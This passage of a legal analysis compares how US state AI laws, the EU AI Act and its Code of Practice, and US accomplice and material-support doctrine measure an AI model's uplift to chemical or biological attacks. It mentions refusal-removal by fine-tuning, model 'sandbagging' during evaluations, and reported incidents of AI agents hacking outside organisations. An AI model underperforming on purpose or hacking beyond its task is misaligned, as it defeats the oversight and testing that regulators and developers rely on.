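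A common definition has advantages. Developers generally release the same model nationwide, and testing it for dangerous capabilities is expensive. If each state had its own casualty threshold and causal test, a company would have to analyse the same results several times, with no obvious gain in safety. Shared wording also gives Congress a text to adopt. Governor Pritzker said at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported.

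There is also a case for leaving the definition loose. The American Enterprise Institute regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. As long as the laws mainly require companies to publish their own methods, an imprecise definition does limited damage. Imprecision matters more when the definition affects whether a company must report an attack, whether a public statement was false, or what an auditor should write. Illinois has increased the number of legal questions that depend on the definition.

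Courts in the three states could interpret "materially contribute" differently, because their case law on causation differs and none of them has to follow the others. The Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on sales and other business dealings that nearly every state has adopted, comes with official comments and an instruction to interpret it so that state law stays uniform. The three AI laws have neither. If one court required but-for causation and another accepted any contribution above the trivial, a cautious developer would have to follow the broader reading everywhere, and the identical wording would do little to simplify compliance.

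By adopting the same definition, the states also lost a chance to learn which test works. If New York had kept its March 2025 wording, developers there would have had a reason to measure how much easier their models made an attack, and other states could have compared the results with California's. It is probably better now to keep the common definition and clarify it. New York's new office has the power to begin clarifying it, and a rule with worked examples would be useful even in states where it had no legal force. California could also amend its definition, but New York and Illinois would then have to follow or give up the common standard.

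## The EU's systemic-risk rules: lower barriers and greater impact

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition of that term does not mention weapons, but a recital and a voluntary code of practice connect it to CBRN attacks. The resulting test has no casualty threshold and no exclusion for public information, so it mostly avoids two of the hardest questions under the American state laws. The main difficulty is the baseline, which changes as models improve.

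### From systemic risk to CBRN weapons

Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or certain other interests. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes businesses that build products on a model or modify it.

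The definition of systemic risk concerns the risk from the model, so a model that can help someone carry out a poisoning in one town may still qualify. Other would-be poisoners could get the same help through every app that runs on the model.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so a model could meet it one year and fall short the next without becoming any less dangerous. The words "specific to" also imply a baseline. Suppose again that the attacker in the running example would have had a 2.5% chance of success with an older chatbot, now well behind the frontier, and 3% with the model. The provider could argue that only the extra half a percentage point comes from high-impact capabilities. It could not use a rival's equally advanced model as the baseline, because that model has high-impact capabilities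 too. The first version of SB 1047 similarly left all covered models out of the baseline.

Ranking models by capability is difficult, so the Act again uses computation as a stand-in. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

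The EU rules first mention weapons in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which notes that models could lower "barriers to entry" for CBRN threats, for example by helping people develop or use weapons. The wording resembles the weapons clause in the 2023 US order but omits "substantially" and "non-experts", so it doesn't specify how large a reduction matters, or for whom. Recitals give a law's reasons and are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

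### Barriers, impact and accidents

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety and security chapter, which lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The CBRN entry covers risks from enabling "attacks or accidents". It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from design to use. According to the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum and not a complete list, so a model that enables an attack in some other way could still fall within the entry.

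"Malicious actors" can have any level of skill. The term would cover Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemists, who were not "non-experts" in the US order's sense. The reference to impact matters most for attackers like them, who already face low barriers. A chemist who injures sixty people with the model's help, instead of twenty without it, has gained a great deal from the model.

Covering both barriers and impact fits the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. With web search, the attacker in the example has a 1% chance of seriously injuring sixty people, or 0.6 expected injuries per attempt. The model raises the chance to 3% and the expected injuries to 1.8. A different model might leave the chance at 1% but show the attacker how to injure 180 people, which also gives 1.8. The Code covers both the first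 model, which lowers a barrier, and the second, which increases the impact. The US order's weapons clause would probably have covered only the first.

The word "accidents" extends the entry to people who mean no harm. If a graduate student followed a model's advice on an experiment and accidentally infected a neighbourhood with a dangerous pathogen, SB 53's weapons clause would not apply because there would be no weapon. The Code covers the risk of such an accident because it refers to "weapons or materials".

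The entry sets no minimum number of casualties, so nobody has to decide whether sixty serious injuries are enough. Scale still matters because, in cases of doubt, signatories must interpret the entry in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A model that could help someone poison a single household would probably fall under the entry only if it could help a great many people do so.

The example is also simpler under the Code because the Code has no exclusion for public information. Under SB 53, lawyers would argue over which of the model's answers had a "substantially similar" public source. The Code lets the provider argue only that public information had already lowered the barrier, and the 1% figure for web search reflects that. The model's selection and correction of facts count to the extent that they made the attack easier.

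However, the Code does not specify what a provider should compare its model with when deciding whether it has "significantly" lowered a barrier. Signatories must gather "model-independent information", and the suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews and market analyses of what other models can do. A careful provider would therefore have the information to compare its model with web search or with rival models. As under the US order, the model's threefold advantage over web search seems significant, but its small advantage over the older chatbot does not.

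### How a provider applies the test

Much of the procedure in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* amounts to measuring uplift, although the entry does not use that word. Signatories first write scenarios of how each risk might occur. One might describe a person without scientific training who spends months planning a chemical release. Signatories choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

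The provider then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Examples include sets of questions, red-teaming and "human uplift studies". These are only examples, so a provider could skip uplift studies if other methods suited the risk.

Testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant misusers at getting results out of a model, which is a separate skill from chemistry. The attacker in the example knows no chemistry but might be good at tricking chatbots, or might have a friend who can remove a model's refusals by further training. If the scenario includes such a person, a model's refusal to answer during a test proves very little. Testers must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse during a test.

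The provider uses the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express these estimates as numbers or as labels such as "moderate", so no provider has to produce figures as exact as 1% and 3%.

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN, it must define and justify measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If a provider sets a tier at a fivefold increase over web search for people without training, the model in the example, at threefold, is below it. But the provider must also apply a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements and safeguards that fail. If attackers could plausibly reach fivefold with better prompts or new tools, a threefold test result is not enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

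Signatories commit to proceeding only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must take whatever measures are needed, which can include withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. SB 53 has no such requirement, although it also lets companies set their own thresholds. The Code also gives outsiders more opportunity to challenge a lenient threshold. The provider must send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the time of release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The provider may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

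### Safe reference models and the problem of small steps

Providers face less of this scrutiny if, for a given risk, a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". They need not hire external evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access afterwards. They may also be excused from publishing summaries and sending updates every six months. The rule saves effort when, for example, a company releases a cheaper version of a model it has already assessed.

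A reference model must have gone through the Code's full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the model, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

To be "similarly safe", the new model must raise no materially different scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase risk. The baseline is therefore an earlier model, not web search or an attacker working alone.

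If each new model could become the reference for the next, many immaterial steps might add up to a material one. Suppose a provider treats any relative increase of up to 5% in an attacker's chance of success as immaterial, and every release uses the full allowance:

| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 3.00% | none |
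| 1st | 3.15% | 5% |
| 5th | 3.83% | 28% |
| 10th | 4.89% | 63% |
| 15th | 6.24% | 108% |

Of a thousand people like the attacker, thirty would succeed with the original model and about sixty-two with the fifteenth. An uplift study would not detect any single step, because researchers would need roughly 200,000 participants in each group to reliably distinguish a 3.15% success rate from a 3% one.

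Whether this can happen depends partly on whether a "similarly safe" model can itself become a reference, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not settle. The better reading is that it can't, because a reference released after July 2025 must have completed "the full" assessment process, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of it. A provider could still argue that such a model has completed every part that applied to it. If similarly safe models can't become references, the second release in the table would be compared with the original, exceed it by just over 10% and fail the provider's own 5% test.

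The Code has other safeguards against gradual increases. The benchmark rule allows only a negligible margin of error, so a provider whose models score higher with every release would have to explain why the gains don't matter. The rule is weaker if both models already score close to full marks, because the benchmark can no longer show a difference between them.

Fixed tiers are a stronger safeguard. A provider must still decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, even if the model is similarly safe to a reference model. If the provider had set a tier at a 4.5% chance of success, the ninth release would cross it, however little it differed from the eighth. If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time for a model already on the market, although the separate duty to keep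 risks acceptable continues throughout.

The security rules also use a moving baseline. Signatories need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk. Stealing the weaker model would gain an attacker little, but each powerful open release reduces the number of models that providers have to guard.

### Reporting serious incidents

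The incident rules set a much lower threshold for a model's contribution to harm than SB 53 does. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several outcomes, including a death or serious harm to a person's health. This wording fits deliberate misuse poorly, because a model that answers an attacker's questions has arguably not malfunctioned. It also refers to AI systems, while the duties discussed here apply to models.

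The Code's wording is clearer. A signatory must report if its model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" the harm, or if the signatory suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The signatory has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, counted from when it becomes aware of the model's involvement.

In the example, the provider would have to report even one serious injury within 15 days, whether or not the model's help was "expert-level". Even if "led to" requires but-for causation, there is surely a reasonable likelihood of it, because two-thirds of attackers who succeed with this model would have failed with web search. If the model had raised the chance of success only from 1% to 1.8%, that share would be 44%, which is too low to show but-for causation on the balance of probabilities but might still require a report.

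The final report must analyse which outputs led to the harm and whether any safeguards failed. Analysing months of conversation would be laborious, but it would produce better evidence of the model's contribution than the American laws are likely to. The Code also recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so providers have less reason to interpret "indirectly" narrowly.

As under SB 53, the deadlines would not apply if the provider discovered the attacker's plans a week before the release. The Code would treat a foiled attack as a "near miss", which can require the provider to update its risk report and send the new version to the AI Office. The Office might then learn of the plot, but perhaps too late to help stop it.

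### Legal status and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind providers either way. A company that does not sign must show another way that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Signing is not a complete defence, because the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

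On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. Procedural rules followed on 10 August. They cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

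A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July; its text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on a system's use, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The regulation's changes to Article 3 do not alter the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities.

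The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The subjects included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

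The first dispute about the scope of the rules concerns hacking, not weapons. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November, the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

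Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such incidents. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. If they are right, the Act also would not yet cover an unreleased model that an employee used to plan a chemical attack. The Code commits signatories to managing risk during development, but it is voluntary and can't widen the Act's scope. The counter-argument is that a provider cannot responsibly release a model whose dangers it ignored while building it, so the duties must begin before release. That is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the exclusion.

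If the running example happened in the EU with a released model, the Commission could ask whether the provider had assessed this kind of attack, tested the model properly and justified its tiers. The number of injuries would not decide whether the provider had broken the law. A fine would go to public funds, and the sixty injured people would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### Objections from industry and safety researchers

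When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first complaint has some force, because "significantly", "appropriate" and "acceptable" are matters of judgement, and a signatory that follows the Code carefully can still be in breach of the Act. A fixed number would be more certain, but it would soon go out of date, and there is no accepted figure for how much uplift is too much. The second complaint is weaker, because a company that thinks the Code goes too far can comply with the Act in another way.

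The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code also criticized the computation threshold. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and make the presumption easier to contest. They also wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

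This would spare small companies a procedure designed for large ones, and it follows the Act's definition, but it has an uncomfortable result for weapons. If only three models can guide a beginner through a chemical attack, the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Once a hundred models can do it, including many that are no longer advanced, the risk is arguably not systemic in the Act's sense, even though far more people can get the same help. Defenders of the relative definition could reply that restricting one more such model would then achieve little. That is reasonable for the hundredth model, but it gives regulators a strong reason to act before the capability spreads.

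Safety advocates worry more about verification. In an open letter, The Future Society, other groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims such as those about computation and test results. The Code partly addresses this by requiring external evaluators, and the Commission can now evaluate models itself. Both safeguards have limits. For example, a provider may proceed without external evaluators if it has searched and found no qualified ones, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

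The Commission also needs specialists who can judge the quality of a provider's chemistry tests. The chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Before the enforcement powers took effect in 2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe.

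## Criminal law on helping attackers: aiding, abetting and material support

Long before AI models existed, judges developed the doctrine of aiding and abetting to decide how much help makes one person answerable for another's crime. Congress later created separate offences for people who support terrorists or teach others to make weapons. Liability under these laws depends mainly on what the helper knew or wanted, and usually on whether a particular person or group received the help. Courts seldom measure the help closely. The AI statutes require neither that state of mind nor a particular recipient, so the size of the contribution matters much more under them.

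### How little help makes an accomplice

Under federal law, a person who aids and abets a federal crime "is punishable as a principal", as if they had committed it themselves. Under the Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (FindLaw, 2025), the accomplice must do something to further the offence and must intend to facilitate it. Courts still use Judge Learned Hand's 1938 phrase that an accomplice participates in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

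Once a prosecutor has proved that intent, almost any help is enough. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court repeated an old rule that the amount of help does not matter, as long as the accomplice did something to aid the crime. The help does not need to have changed the outcome. In *State v. Tally* (1894), a judge knew that his brothers-in-law were pursuing a man to kill him. When someone telegraphed the man a warning, the judge telegraphed the operator not to deliver it. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the judge could be an accomplice even if the man would have died anyway, because making the killing easier was enough.

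Suppose a friend of the attacker in the running example knew about the planned chemical release and fetched a pair of rubber gloves to help. The friend would be guilty, although the gloves barely affected the attacker's chance of success. The developer's model tripled that chance, but the developer would not be guilty, because it didn't know about the plan or want it to succeed. An uplift study would rank the model's contribution above the friend's.

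### Six factors for "substantial assistance"

Injured people can also sue an accomplice for damages. The civil rule requires more help than the criminal one, because the assistance must be "substantial". The leading case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 1983.

Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a burglar who went out most evenings and came home with jewellery and antiques. She kept the books, had his customers make their cheques out to her and falsified her tax returns. Welch killed a man named Michael Halberstam during a burglary. Hamilton was not there, and nobody showed that she knew about the killing, but the court held her liable for it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises the three elements that the court required:

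- the person who received the help committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
- the defendant was "generally aware" of playing a part in something illegal when giving the help;
- the defendant "knowingly and substantially" assisted the wrong.

The *Halberstam* court listed six factors for deciding whether help was substantial. They are the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

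In the running example, three of these factors favour the sixty injured people, because a chemical attack is a grave act and the model helped a good deal, over months. The other three favour the developer, which was not present at the release, had only a customer relationship with the attacker, and knew nothing of the plan. The *Halberstam* court did not say how to weigh a split like this.

In Hamilton's case, foreseeability extended her liability from one wrong to another. She had knowingly helped with the burglaries, and she was liable for a killing she did not plan because violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also uses the word "foreseeable", but it does not require the developer to have knowingly helped with any wrong.

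### *Twitter v. Taamneh*: services open to everyone

In the early hours of 1 January 2017, a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people and injured 69 at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one of the dead, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a 2016 statute, the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act. It lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", if a designated foreign terrorist organisation was behind the act. The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that recommendation algorithms had spread its videos, and that the companies knew this and removed too little of its content.

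The trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived it, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. The Court accepted that the family had met the first two *Halberstam* elements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. The claim failed on the third element, knowing and substantial assistance.

The Court first noted that the companies had built platforms and algorithms that matched any content with any user likely to view it, and that they had treated ISIS like their billions of other users. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, compared them to mobile-phone companies, which do not abet a drug deal just because the dealers arranged it by phone. Most of the complaint concerned the companies' failure to remove content, and the law rarely punishes inaction unless the defendant had a separate duty to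 act.

The connection to the attack was also remote. Nobody alleged that ISIS had used the platforms to plan it, or that the gunman had used them at all. If providing general services to ISIS were enough for liability, the companies would have been liable for every ISIS attack.

The U.S. Supreme Court judged knowledge and assistance together, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. If the help was slight or remote, the plaintiff needs strong evidence that the defendant meant to assist. If it was "direct and extraordinary", a court can more readily infer conscious participation. The Supreme Court said the appeals court had been wrong to treat the six factors as unrelated and to focus on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. It should have asked whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with ISIS's acts. An uplift study measures something very close to a service's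 value to an attacker, so it would address only part of the Court's test.

The developer in the running example has a weaker defense than the platforms in *Taamneh* in some respects. The attacker planned the release with the model's help, so the connection to the attack is direct. The model also composed its answers, whereas the platforms carried messages that ISIS had written. Advising a criminal is a traditional form of abetting. The Court also left open the possibility that someone who sells sufficiently "dangerous wares" to a terrorist group might be liable for a foreseeable attack. The developer would reply that its model answered this customer as it would have answered anyone, and that no one at the company took part in the conversations. On those facts the developer would probably win.

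The result could change if, in the second month, an automated monitor flagged the account and an employee read the transcripts and understood the plan, but the company kept the account open. The company would then be giving substantial help to a particular person whose purpose it knew. A developer that reads conversations and responds inadequately is therefore at greater legal risk under this doctrine than one that never reads them. Federal courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Knowing only that some users are dangerous would not normally be enough.

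It is also unclear whether a company knows what a user has told its model. An attacker's message, such as "I want to poison people", could be stored on the company's computers without any employee seeing it. Courts ordinarily attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, but a model is not an employee. A court could extend the rule to models, but it would then be treating a company as aware of millions of conversations at once.

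The statute in *Taamneh* would not cover an attacker who acted alone, so the sixty victims would need to rely on state law. State courts may define aiding and abetting differently. Justice Jackson, concurring, warned that the opinion's general principles do not necessarily carry over to other contexts. A Lawfare article argues that the Court in effect rewrote the statute, because Congress had named *Halberstam* as the proper framework and the Court "crafted a new standard". That criticism is only partly fair, since the *Halberstam* court had said that later courts should adapt its test.

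### Gun makers and internet providers

Two later decisions made it harder to hold a company liable for what its customers do. In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their guns, but not if they knowingly violated a law on gun sales. Mexico therefore argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

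The Supreme Court accepted that some dealers make such sales and that the manufacturers know it, but it ruled unanimously for the manufacturers. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Mexico had not identified a specific illegal sale, and the manufacturers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers. The manufacturers had also not made their serial numbers impossible to deface, but federal law did not require them to, and the Court would not treat the omission as help. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the decision correct. It notes that the case depended on aiding and abetting because the statute does not let plaintiffs win by proving negligence alone.

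Under this reasoning, a company does not become an accomplice merely because it is almost certain that somebody will misuse its product. Suppose again that ten people like the attacker use the model each year, each with a 3% chance of success. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Under *Smith & Wesson*, the developer resembles an "ordinary merchant" who knows that a fraction of buyers will commit crimes, but the same calculation would be good evidence of a foreseeable and material risk under SB 53.

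The Court contrasted the gun makers with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), which sold morphine by post to a doctor who was illegally dealing in it. According to extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month. That is about 300 times as much morphine. After federal officials warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier, it gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it learned that a customer was planning an attack and then offered that customer a cheaper subscription and better tools.

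The other decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), concerned copyright. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to infringe copyright. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

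All nine justices ruled for Cox, and seven joined an opinion that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A service with substantial lawful uses does not count as tailored to infringement. A general-purpose chatbot plainly has such uses, while a model trained only to design nerve agents would not.

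*Cox* bears on the AI statutes partly because of their wording. For decades, courts held that a person who knows of an infringement and "materially contributes" to it could be liable (Morgan Lewis, *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority "seemingly rejected" this standard. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* (2026), a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, discusses potential implications for generative AI services.

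*Cox* gives a developer only a weak argument that "materially contribute" in SB 53 also requires intent. In the old copyright formula, those words described the help, and a separate phrase required knowledge. SB 53 has no such phrase, and its definition refers to a foreseeable risk instead. California also enacted SB 53 six months before the *Cox* decision. The older copyright cases might still help a court decide how large a "material" contribution must be, but the defendants in those cases already knew about the infringement.

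Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She wrote that it would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who announced that a rival had cut him off for piracy. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent if the defendant knew that a wrong was substantially certain to follow. Her example in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion is a person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox would still escape liability, because a notice identified a connection and not the individual using it. The developer whose employee had read the attacker's transcripts would face a much greater risk of liability under her approach than under the majority's, although *Cox* interprets only the Copyright Act.

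### Material support and "expert advice or assistance"

Congress has also created two offences of helping terrorists, both in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Section 2339A punishes anyone who provides "material support or resources", "knowing or intending" that they will be used to prepare or carry out any of a long list of crimes, including offences involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Section 2339B punishes anyone who knowingly provides such support to a foreign terrorist organisation. The helper must know that the organisation engages in terrorism or that the government has designated it, but need not know of any planned attack. The maximum sentence is 15 years under section 2339A and 20 years under section 2339B, or life under either if someone dies as a result.

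Both sections share a definition that covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", except medicine and religious materials. The word "material" does not seem to set a minimum amount, since the definition lists kinds of support but no quantities. The Congressional Research Service describes one argument for this breadth, which is that a donation to a group's peaceful work frees an equal sum for its violence. On that view, prosecutors do not need to show that the support made an attack easier.

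Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the definition of material support in 2001 and explained the term in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* (2010). The term means advice or assistance "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The U.S. Code defines "training" as teaching designed to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". Showing someone how to carry out a particular chemical reaction would be training, while a lecture course on organic chemistry would presumably be general knowledge.

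The federal phrase resembles SB 53's "expert-level assistance" but sets a lower standard. The federal definition depends on the kind of knowledge the advice comes from, while SB 53's standard depends on how good the help is. If a laboratory technician explains how to keep a reaction from overheating, that is "expert advice" under federal law because it derives from technical knowledge, but it may be too elementary to be "expert-level". The model's months of selecting facts and correcting mistakes therefore fit the federal definition easily, but whether they meet SB 53's standard is debatable. The federal definition also has no exclusion for public information, so it doesn't matter that every fact was in some library.

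A California court could not simply borrow the federal definition, because that would give the word "level" no effect. Its distinction between a specific skill and general knowledge would be more useful. A regulator could treat a model's explanation of how toxins affect the body as general knowledge, and its diagnosis of what went wrong in one user's experiment as training in a skill. This would separate the two kinds of help without a search for public sources, though many answers would contain both.

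The developer in the example would not have committed either offence, because it did not know or intend that the attacker would use the model for a chemical weapons crime, and the attacker did not belong to a terrorist organisation. However, a developer that knowingly provides an account to a designated organisation has probably violated section 2339B, even if the organisation uses it only to translate leaflets about clean water. The account is a "service" even though it provides no uplift for an attack.

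The Supreme Court upheld that kind of breadth in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated organisation, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations for relief. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid this. It found that the teaching imparted a specific skill, and that knowing of the organisation's connection to terrorism was enough for liability, even if the teachers wanted only peace. The majority accepted the government's view that peaceful help can free up a violent group's resources and give it legitimacy.

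The ruling is narrow because the statute covers only support given to an organisation, under its direction or in coordination with it, and leaves people free to speak independently in its favour. The Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists, or extend the same ban to domestic organisations. A developer that releases a model publicly is not coordinating with anyone, so *Humanitarian Law Project* gives little support to a law punishing the developer for helping an unknown user.

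### Instructions and free speech

In 1999, Congress made it a crime under 18 U.S.C. 842(p) to teach the making or use of an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about it "in whole or in part". The person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. If prosecutors prove the person's own intent, they do not need to show that there was a particular recipient.

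A person can violate section 842(p) even if no attack takes place and the information is public or useless. For example, someone who photocopies a page of a library book for a person they know is planning a bombing commits the offence. The federal definition of "weapon of mass destruction" includes any weapon designed to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, with no minimum number of victims. The running example meets every requirement of section 842(p) except the one for the developer's state of mind.

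That requirement exists partly to protect free speech. Before Congress passed the section, the Justice Department studied bomb-making instructions and found them widely available in books and online. It advised that a ban could survive a constitutional challenge if limited to people who intended or knew of the criminal use. A ban without that limit would have covered chemists, novelists and mining engineers who have good reasons to write about explosives.

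The best-known case on published instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and his nurse, following many of the directions in *Hit Man*, a manual sold by post. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting. For the purposes of its motion to end the case, Paladin conceded that it had intended to assist would-be murderers and that the book had assisted this killer. It argued that the First Amendment protected the book anyway.

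The federal appeals court disagreed, and Paladin settled before trial. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish someone for advocating crime unless the speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The *Rice* court held that this rule protects abstract advocacy but not step-by-step directions for murder sold with the intention of helping murderers. It also said that in some contexts the First Amendment may bar liability based only on foreseeability, or on knowledge that someone could misuse the information. No AI developer is likely to concede such an intention, as Paladin did, so *Rice* would help the developer in the example more than the people suing it.

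Courts have protected publishers even more firmly against negligence claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

Scholars disagree about whether a model's answers deserve the same protection. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that they generally do, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody communicates anything when a model produces text, so safety laws may restrict it more freely. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's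 output as speech. That preliminary ruling leaves the question open.

Salib's argument is more convincing about the company as speaker than about the user as listener. A developer does not choose or even see most of its model's answers, so it is odd to call them the developer's speech. But a student who asks how nerve agents work still has an interest in the answer, even if a model wrote it. The dispute matters less for SB 53 than it would have for SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and keep their promises, while SB 1047 could have stopped a model's release because of what it might tell people.

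### Knowledge of a plan or awareness of a risk

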